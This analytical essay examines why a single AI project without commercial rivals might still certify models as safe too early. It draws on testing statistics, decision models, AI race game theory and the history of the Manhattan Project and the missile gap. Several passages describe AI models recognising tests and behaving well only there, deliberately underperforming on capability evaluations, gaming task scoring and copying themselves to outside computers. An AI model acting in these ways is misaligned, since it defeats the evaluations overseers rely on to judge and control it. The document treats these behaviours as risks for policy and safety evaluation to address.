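# Pressures to declare AI models safe inside a project without commercial competitors

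## What is a project without commercial competitors, and what does declaring a model safe involve?

A single AI project is one organisation that develops the most capable AI in its country or bloc and has no commercial competitor there. No such project is publicly known to exist. Several companies build the most capable models, and people who fear that one of them will approve a dangerous model too early often cite commercial racing, which is haste caused by fear of losing customers, investors or a technical lead to another company. A single project would have nobody to race in that sense, but it might still hurry. How much it hurries depends partly on who runs it and partly on what someone must know and do before declaring a model safe.

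### The forms a single project could take

The most familiar form is a national project under the United States government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes one in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. They compare the national project with a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one, where companies compete under little regulation, and rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. They list corporate racing as a drawback of the Light-Touch world and an arms race as a drawback of the national project. These ratings are the judgment of two researchers with a declared preference, and nobody has measured the risks.

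The best-known official call for a national effort came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 to monitor the security implications of trade with China and make recommendations. The first recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across all cognitive domains. The Manhattan Project was the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb.

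The recommendation is narrower than that name suggests. According to the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary*, the Commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the AI supply chain, which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers' orders. It did not ask Congress to merge companies, and those under contract could go on competing for customers, staff and the contracts themselves, so the programme would not by itself be a single project. A commentary in Mint makes a related point, calling the atomic bomb and AI "polar opposites" because the government initiated and oversaw the whole of the bomb project.

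In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers the stronger case, in which the government directly controls all AGI development. She takes no position on whether this is likely or wise, but she sketches a legal route to it. The Defense Production Act allows the executive to control the distribution of essential materials and to compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government used these powers to take most of the available computing hardware, nobody outside the project could train a leading model, even though no company would formally have changed hands. She adds that lawyers would contest this, especially if Congress or the courts had not approved it.

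The same limits on hardware could instead produce a licensed monopoly, in which one private company keeps its owners and managers while the state prevents comparable work elsewhere.

An international project would pool control among governments. The most concrete version is Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites. Member countries would need the project's permission for any training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). The project would own the resulting models and hire one or more companies to build them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, but deploying a model would take two thirds, so it could not deploy one alone. The author presents the draft as a work in progress and has since become more hesitant about the whole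 idea.

### What disappears with the competitors

Which commercial pressures disappear depends on the project's form. A project that the state owns and funds outright has no market share to defend, no investors to reassure, and no reason to bring a launch forward because another company has announced one. In Forethought's version, countries and companies would buy equity and share the profits, so a delayed model would still cost them money even though no rival gained from the delay. A licensed monopoly would face the same financial pressure. The Commission's programme would leave all of the commercial pressures in place.

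Any of these projects could also face pressures that do not come from the market. A hostile state may be working on the same technology. Politicians may want a result by a certain date, and may already have spent a great deal of money. Staff may believe in the mission, and leaders may have staked their reputations on it. The merger would also mean that a researcher who thinks a model is unsafe could no longer take that opinion to a competitor.

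### Where things stand in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, within hours of one another, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued that companies should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but Congress had passed no new law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. All of these proposals assume that there will still be several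 companies.

Some people want to end that arrangement. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not stay in the hands of a few rich owners. Some on the political right also support a larger state role. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocks supporters of President Trump for backing federal ownership stakes in private companies. Such stakes would not necessarily create a single project, since a government can own shares in several competing firms. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes such demands as a recurring feature of technological revolutions, made each time in the name of safety, security or jobs.

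The USCC itself seems to have turned to other subjects. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to finished models, but none of its ten chapter titles refers to an American AGI programme.

### How a project declares a model safe

A safety declaration is a formal statement by a responsible person or body that a model's risk is below a set limit. The signer is whoever must approve the model before it can proceed, whether or not the next step is a public launch. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that harm can begin during training or while only the developer's own staff use the model. A spy could steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), an insider could misuse the model, or the model could copy itself to outside computers. A state project with no product to sell would therefore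 still need declarations, for instance before it trained a larger model or gave an existing one wider permissions.

Declaring a model safe starts with tests. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research on its own. Others check whether the model deceives its users or games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends testing and reporting at regular intervals, whenever a listed capability appears, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a fixed factor. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. In her September 2025 survey of the companies' policies, the factor was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those factors would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing respectively.

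The project then compares the results with a threshold, which should be set before the results come in. Hastings-Woodhouse found that these thresholds were often vague in practice. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in the fourth of its safety levels, although it expected to reach that level within two years. Only xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not decided which scores would trigger which response. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor's administration revoked, required developers of the largest models to report the findings of their safety exercises but did not specify which tests to run.

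The next step is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The team must show why the model is safe, not merely report that it has found no problems. The easiest argument to make is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Once capability tests rule that out, the team has to argue that its safeguards would stop a model that tried to do harm, or that the model would not try. Those arguments need evidence about behaviour, which is much harder to get.

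The last step is for someone to sign off on the model as safe. In the companies, that person belongs to the organisation that built the model. For a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the decision to a board of technical experts with binding legal authority, one of several safeguards people have proposed.

### Why the evidence leaves room for judgment

If testers put a model through a scenario *n* times and it never misbehaves, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only misbehaviour rates above roughly 3/*n*. This is because a model with a true misbehaviour rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of such a clean record, and that chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. After a thousand clean runs, testers therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if staff or customers used the model a million times daily. Ruling out a rate above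 one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

Even that calculation holds only if the test resembles real use, and the problem is worse because models can recognise tests. Staged emergencies often look staged, and a model trained on a large share of the internet has absorbed plenty of text about how researchers evaluate AI. Researchers have seen models write in their reasoning, before answering, that a situation is probably a test. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, three million clean runs are very little evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities.

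Capability tests can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers asked in the wrong way, and abilities sometimes appear in larger models without warning. Experts also disagree about how suspicious to be at the outset. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere "from very easy to impossible". Two competent, honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether to sign, so pressure could sway a signer without anyone falsifying a result.

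### Claiming that risk is low, and accepting risk

Someone who signs off on a model may be asserting that its risk is below the limit, which is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine. Or they may be deciding to go ahead even though the risk is above the limit or unknown. That is a decision about how much risk to accept, and in a state project it arguably belongs to elected leaders more than to engineers.

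A simple formula shows the difference between judging how safe a model is and deciding whether to use it. Let *p* be the probability that using the model leads to a catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit of going ahead now instead of waiting. On the simplest account of rational choice, a leader should proceed when *p* × *L* is smaller than *B*. News that a hostile state is six months behind may raise *B* a great deal, but it doesn't change *p*, except by adding the chance that the state steals the model. A leader who says "the risk is one in fifty and we must take it" may be reckless, but has kept the urgency out of the risk estimate. If the same leader lets the urgency lower the estimate and reports one in ten thousand, people further up the chain can't weigh the real risk against the benefit.

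The two acts overlap when someone sets the threshold, since choosing a limit means accepting whatever risk lies below it. Ackerman attacks a draft bill on this ground, one that Anthropic supports. By his hostile account, regulators would step in only when a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, and he reads this as permission to do anything less. Any limit above zero can be read that way. This is a fair objection to where the limit is set, but whether a given model falls below it is a separate question.

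Forethought's treaty also blurs the distinction between finding that a risk is small and deciding to accept it. It defines a "safe" model partly as one that has been tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control. This requirement doesn't specify how low the risk must be. The members would then vote on deployment, and with a two-thirds majority they could accept a risk on behalf of their countries without reducing it.

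### When a signature comes too early

Premature certification means signing a safety declaration before the evidence meets the project's own standard. This definition lets an outsider check a declaration against dated documents without first settling how dangerous AI is. However, a project with a weak standard could sign almost anything without signing early, and if the threshold is as vague as some of those that Hastings-Woodhouse found, nobody could show that a signature was premature. Private misgivings alone do not make a certification premature. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If a company released such a model after it had passed every test the company had promised to run, the certification would not be premature in this sense, even though those employees might well be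 right about the danger.

In a hypothetical example, a project decides in January that no model may run unsupervised on its network until two separate teams have each finished a set of sabotage tests. By June, one team has found nothing and the other is halfway through, and the director signs a statement that the model meets the standard. This is premature certification, even if the second team later finds nothing either. If the director had instead written that the tests were incomplete and given her reasons for going ahead anyway, she would have openly accepted a risk without certifying the model.

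Now suppose that both teams finish and the model fails. The staff review the failures and find that a third of them came from faulty scoring. They discard the faulty tasks, the model passes on the rest, and the director signs. Under a strict reading of the definition, she was wrong to sign, because the model did not meet the standard in force when testing began, but a rule against repairing broken tests would be absurd. The certification was premature because the staff examined only the failures, so the correction could only move the result towards approval. The scoring may have been just as faulty on tasks that the model appeared to pass, but nobody had a reason to check. Everyone involved may have thought they were merely fixing a mistake. If reviewers had checked every task without knowing the results, and the project had set the corrected standard before running the tests again, the second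 signature would have rested on a prior standard like any other.

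## Why would anyone sign too early with no rival in the market?

Commercial competition is only one reason to hurry, and the calculation below shows how much haste other pressures could produce without it. In this example, a signer can either approve a model today or have it tested for one more month first. The numbers are invented to illustrate how different pressures combine and are not estimates for any real project.

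### When another month of testing is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that the model has a hidden dangerous flaw, *d* the chance that another month of testing would find that flaw, and *L* the harm if the project misses it. Let *B* be the public benefit of having the model in use a month earlier. The extra month prevents harm only if the flaw exists and the testers find it, so on average it prevents *p* × *d* × *L* of harm, but the public loses *B*. Waiting is worth it when *p* × *d* × *L* is larger than *B*, so approval is justified only when *p* is below *B*/(*d* × *L*).

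If *B* = 1, *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.5, the justified limit is 1/500, or 0.2%. A signer who approves at *p* = 2% gains the public one unit of benefit but gives up ten units of expected protection. Each clean month of testing roughly halves *p*, so a model that starts at 2% needs four clean months to get below the limit.

The limit depends heavily on *d*, which nobody has measured for AI. Gan (2026) builds an economic model around this uncertainty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His main scenario uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger, and putting all of the developer's computing power into safety would remove about 21%. If those percentages are used for *d*, the justified limit rises to 1.2% and 0.5% respectively.

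A project with weak tests can justify ending its testing earlier than a project with good ones, because it makes little sense to wait for tests that are unlikely to find anything. This gives a director who wants early approval an incentive to withhold resources from the test team.

### Adding the signer's own reasons

A real signer may also care about things that do not enter the public's calculation, or may weigh the public's interests differently. Four additions cover most of them:

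- *K* is what the signer gains by meeting a date or saving a reputation.
- *h* is the monthly chance, as the signer believes it to be, that a foreign rival gets ahead, and *R* is the loss if that happens.
- *C* is the commercial gain from approving a month earlier.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the signer takes into account.

All gains and losses use the same units as *B*, so *K* = 4 means the signer cares as much about the date as about four months of public benefit. The signer's limit becomes (*B* + *K* + *hR* + *C*)/(*d* × *s* × *L*). With *K* = 4, *h* = 1% and *R* = 500, the date adds 4 to the numerator and the fear of the rival adds 5.

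| Case | Reasons to approve now | *d* × *s* × *L* | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit only, no foreign rival | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Signer in a competing company (*C* = 10) | 1 + 4 + 5 + 10 = 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Signer in a single project (*C* = 0) | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 | 500 | 2% |
| Single project, signer counts half the harm (*s* = 0.5) | 1 + 4 + 5 = 10 | 250 | 4% |

Removing the commercial motive halves the signer's limit, but leaves it ten times higher than the limit based on public benefit alone. The merger helps more when *C* is larger. If *C* were 100, a signer in a company would accept a 22% chance of a flaw, and ending competition would remove most of the problem. The example shows that a single project could still sign too early, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

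The last row matters because a merger could change *s*, the share of harm the signer considers, as well as *C*, the commercial gain. She may discount harm that falls on foreigners, or that will come to light only after she has left the job. Secrecy could make this worse by making it harder for outsiders to trace a disaster to her decision. If the merger removed *C* but also halved *s*, she would be exactly as hasty as before.

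Economists have modeled, in general terms, why a developer might move too fast even without a competitor. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a developer goes faster than society would want if it ignores part of the harm to society or captures an outsized share of the gains. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

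### When fear of a rival is a good reason

Unlike *K*, the term *hR* can belong in the public's calculation. If there really is a 1% chance that a hostile state gets ahead during the extra month, and that this would mean a loss of 500 units, the public bears the loss too. The justified limit is then (1 + 5)/500, or 1.2%, so a signer can defend approving at a 1% risk, which would be indefensible with no rival.

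If the true chance is 0.1%, the justified limit falls to 0.3%, but a signer who still believes the chance is 1% will approve at anything up to 2%. Tripling her estimate to 3% raises her limit to 4%, the same as that of the signer in a competing company, so it has the same effect on her as restoring the entire commercial motive.

The person signing may sincerely believe that a rival makes delay dangerous. But she probably can't check the intelligence on the rival herself, and the people who supply it may have their own reasons to expect the worst. She should count only the danger that the month's delay would add, because a rival who would get ahead anyway is no reason to skip the tests. This calculation treats the rival's behavior as fixed, whereas in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman each team chooses how careful to be based on what it knows about the others.

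### How a loose limit becomes a low estimate

So far the signer has been free to use her own limit. Suppose instead that the project's rule requires *p* to be below 0.2%, she would accept 2%, and her testers report 1%. She could wait for about three more clean months. She could ask her superiors for an exception, but then she would have to explain why the project should accept five times the permitted risk, and having promised the minister a June date would look like a poor reason in writing. Or somebody could find reasons to think that the 1% estimate was too pessimistic.

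The third route is attractive because it leaves the rule intact. Nobody has to defend a higher risk, and the paperwork shows that the model passed. The pressure to approve now affects the estimate instead of the decision, which makes it much harder for outsiders to see.

The risk estimate can often move a long way. Gan quotes a 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example, 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures cover different events and periods, so they aren't directly comparable, and none concerns a flaw in a particular model. But if informed people differ this much about the overall danger, a fivefold revision for one model would not look scandalous. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives a reason to distrust such a revision. The scientists and laboratories best placed to learn about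 a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

A deadline can make the problem worse, as Gan's scenario shows. In it, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit delay. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling. Getting below the ceiling requires halving the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the work needs at least 17 months, and the schedule allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can keep both promises.

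Gan assumes that the developer follows the rule, so in his model either the date or the risk ceiling has to change. In a real project, the assessed risk could change instead. An official who has promised both a date and a ceiling can appear to keep both promises if the assessors find the model a little safer than they had thought. A project with no commercial rival could face this pressure, which requires only a ceiling, a date and disappointing research.

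### Choosing when to stop testing

Testers can also influence the verdict without misreporting anything. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) study a tester who pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to approve the product. Both see every result. The tester gains from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

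If the tester can make one final request for approval, she tests until the evidence is just strong enough to persuade the evaluator, then stops, because more testing could only hurt her. Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 9 from approving a bad one, so he approves when he is at least 90% sure it is good. Suppose also that there are 100 products, half of them bad, and that testing is free and instant. The tester gives up on a product only when she is certain it is bad, and otherwise stops when it is exactly 90% likely to be good. The evaluator then approves all 50 good products and between five and six bad ones.

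The evidence behind each of those approvals is honest, and the evaluator is right to be 90% sure. But his expected gain from approving is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9). The research has given him nothing of value because the tester ended it when it suited her.

Henry and Ottaviani then give the evaluator more power. If he can send the tester back for more evidence, he demands more than 90%. If he can instead commit to a standard before the research starts, he sets it above 90% but lower than in the first case, because a very strict standard would make the tester give up on good products. When research is free and nobody minds waiting, committing in advance eliminates mistaken approvals.

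However, Henry and Ottaviani find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society does better if the tester, rather than the evaluator, decides when to stop testing. The evaluator does not pay for the tests and ignores the tester's benefit from approval, so he asks for too much evidence. A safety office with an unlimited right to demand more tests could therefore also do harm.

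The drug-approval model probably understates the risk of early approval in a single AI project. Its evaluator has no deadline and no reputation tied to the product. A signer who works for the project may want approval almost as much as the testers do, in which case a 90% standard drops to 80% before anyone has run a test. The model also assumes truthful reporting. Its conclusions would still hold if the tester saw the results privately and chose what to disclose, but only if the evaluator knew how long the research had lasted. A signer who sees ten clean tests therefore needs to know whether the team ran ten or fifty.

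Testers can also choose what to test. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to select a favourable sample before seeking approval. They did this largely as theory predicted, and they benefited from it. An AI team that knows where its model tends to fail has the same opportunity when it chooses test scenarios. The participants playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory, so a project's signers may not correct for selective testing as a perfectly rational evaluator would.

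### The argument that waiting costs lives

Even without a rival, waiting may have a serious downside, because *B* may be very large. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die in it every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If successful AI raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching it at once would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%.

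That figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models the choice facing a signer who can wait for more tests. He lets the risk fall as safety work proceeds and finds the date after which waiting would lose more life than it saved. His equations imply that if safety work halves the risk every year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 3.4%, which takes roughly two and a half years starting from 20%. If safety work halves the risk every month, the best time is when the risk reaches about 0.3%. So even someone who fully counts the life lost to delay should wait for a low risk if testing is productive, and the dispute is again largely about *d*.

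Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a powerful system first exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it at scale. He is therefore arguing for patience at the point when a signer has a finished model in front of her. He adds that the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their decision.

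In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Counting future generations would raise *L*, and a tenfold increase would cut the limit in the invented example from 0.2% to 0.02%. One critic in the online discussion of the paper feared that people would quote its surgery comparison in support of acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it, as a signer under pressure might well do.

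Bostrom also raises the opposite danger, that a single dominant actor could keep finding reasons to postpone a launch. Competition would probably stop a group of developers from postponing one forever. In the formula, a signer who expects blame for a disaster but none for a delay has a negative *K*, and she might refuse to sign long after the evidence justified signing.

### What the calculation leaves out

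The formula compares approving now with approving a month later. It doesn't address whether the project should approve the model at all. With weak tests (*d* = 0.1), the justified risk limit is 1%. A model at that limit still carries an expected harm of ten units, equal to ten months of public benefit. If further testing can't reduce the risk, the right response may be to redesign or abandon the model.

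The formula also assumes that the project can fix or withhold a model once testers find a flaw, and that tests never raise false alarms. It treats approval as all or nothing, although a project could start with a few users and expand. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting from learning by using a technology more widely. Some flaws may appear only in use, and another month of laboratory testing would not reveal those. But wider use may be impossible to reverse, so Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend capping how fast the developer can expand, with the regulator adjusting the cap as evidence comes in.

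Finally, the model under test may affect *d*. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats an evaluation as a game between the evaluator and an AI that may have goals its developers did not intend. If a model with such goals recognised the tests and behaved well in them, the extra month of testing would find almost nothing, and a signer who still believed that *d* was 0.5 would wrongly halve her estimate of *p* after every clean month.

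## How do beliefs about an adversary's progress produce haste?

The signer in the last calculation assumed a fixed chance that a foreign rival would get ahead, but that chance also depends on the rival's choices. If each side cuts its precautions because it expects the other to, both can take risks that neither would take alone. A mistake about one side's progress can then change what both sides do.

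### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

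A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore holds back as long as

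*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it sets its safety level *s* to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or to total safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and runs a 50% risk of disaster. If the lead doubles, the risk falls to zero. If the lead stays at 0.3 and enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 70%. The follower never overtakes in any of these cases, and the leader gives up safety only to make overtaking unattractive.

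A leader that misjudges its lead will choose the wrong level of safety. Suppose the enmity and the true lead are both 0.6, but the leader believes its lead is only 0.15. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster, when it could have run no risk.

Now suppose the leader instead overestimates its lead, believing it is 0.6 when it is 0.15. It takes full precautions, and a rival who notices this can win with a safety level just under 0.85. The leader then loses the race, but the risk of disaster is only about 15%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.34 (0.4 × 0.85), compared with 0.25 if it had known its true lead. So at this level of enmity, overconfidence does less harm than fear, even to the overconfident side. At an enmity of 1, the leader would get nothing from losing, so it would be better off knowing its true lead.

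### Numbers, hostility and information

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. They draw capabilities evenly from a range between 0 and μ. A large μ means that talent matters more than corner-cutting. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
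|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions and are not forecasts, but most of the effects go in the direction one would expect. Hostility raises the risk. Extra teams usually raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and talent matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

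Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams with no information are always the safest, because none of them can tell whether cutting corners would decide who wins. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

### When the domestic teams merge

Reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk in the bottom row of the table from 67% to 42%. This seems to support a merger, but the model uses the same level of enmity for every pair of teams. A merger of domestic companies would still leave the foreign state as a rival, and it is probably the most hostile one.

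The leader has to keep its safety level *s* below Δ/*e* (its lead divided by the enmity) for every rival, so the rival with the lowest Δ/*e* sets the level of safety. Merging the domestic teams therefore helps only if that rival is domestic. Suppose a domestic rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a foreign rival is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits safety to 0.4 and the foreign one to 0.5, so the merger raises safety from 0.4 to 0.5. If the foreign rival is only 0.2 behind, it limits safety to 0.2, and the merger changes nothing.

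Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether a merger could help by increasing the West's lead over China, which would give the merged project more time to pause later. Pooling all Western computing power would probably speed up the project. But China might centralise its own work in response or try harder to steal the model, and a large bureaucracy might slow the Western project down. If a government justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders would also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead. Forethought, which describes its analysis as a rough research note, calls the net effect unclear and guesses that racing with China would intensify.

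### What later models change

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is worth a lot of risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter, *m*, for how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is half a unit higher wins about 62% of the time when *m* = 1 and over 99% of the time when *m* = 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's odds only slightly, so states are more careful.

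Adding luck also changes the finding about information. If each state already knows its own capability, making all states' capabilities public increases the risk only when races are highly decisive (above about *m* = 6 in the main simulation). In less decisive races, openness reduces the risk, because a weak state that learns how far behind it is has less reason to gamble. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a weapon. If AI develops in the same way, the temptation to cut corners would be strongest near the end of a project, when someone has to sign off on the model's safety.

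Both models also make a more important assumption, that a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. If a disaster is worth −*C* to the follower instead of 0, the same derivation gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + *C*)/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, raising *C* from 0 to 1 reduces the risk from 50% to zero. A leader can therefore be careful if it knows that its rival is afraid of a disaster.

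Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of two states that can either race or pause. If both think losing control would be harmful enough, each prefers to pause, whatever the other does. If they expect less harm and are near parity, they race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The level of hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

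Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and stop. Even a monopolist in their model keeps developing as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. For example, it would take a step that raised profits by 2% and carried a 1% risk. Two firms that can instantly see each other stop go at least as far as the monopolist, but there is a limit to how much further they go. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if neither firm trusts the other to be rational, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

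A companion paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models developers that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a developer that cheats build a bigger lead and makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Both papers are about companies, although the authors think the results may apply to the United States and China. The papers don't really contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who ask what happens when a team learns how capable its rival is, which is different from learning whether the rival has stopped. A single project that keeps everything secret would withhold both kinds of information.

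### The German bomb

American officials often compare AI with the Manhattan Project. As Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The original project began with fear of a rival. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany also had some of the world's best physicists, so it was reasonable to think it might build a bomb first.

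By the middle of 1942, the German authorities had decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and their physicists were working on a reactor with modest funds. The Americans did not know this, and most of the Manhattan Project's spending came later.

The evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading physicist in the German programme. The papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of building one soon, as he described in his book *Alsos* (1947). General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. He got it in April 1945, when the mission reached an experimental reactor at Haigerloch that had never sustained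 a chain reaction. Germany surrendered in May, before the Americans had tested a bomb.

The work continued because it already had other purposes. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge in 1942 he had come to see Russia as the enemy, and had run the project on that basis. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left after learning that there was no German bomb, but almost nobody else did. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

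Continuing the Manhattan Project once Germany was no longer a rival was not necessarily irrational. The war with Japan was killing people every month, and an official could honestly have counted those deaths as a reason not to delay. But nobody had given Japan as the reason for starting the project, and few people had thought Japan was close to a bomb. Fear of a German bomb had justified the hurry, yet the loss of that rival did not lead the project's managers to ask whether they could now be slower and more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who wrote that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious.

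### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from one country to the other. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. The secret estimates, since declassified, were also alarming:

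| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| US Air Force, August 1960 | 200 by mid-1961 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 by mid-1961 |
| US Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 by mid-1961 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
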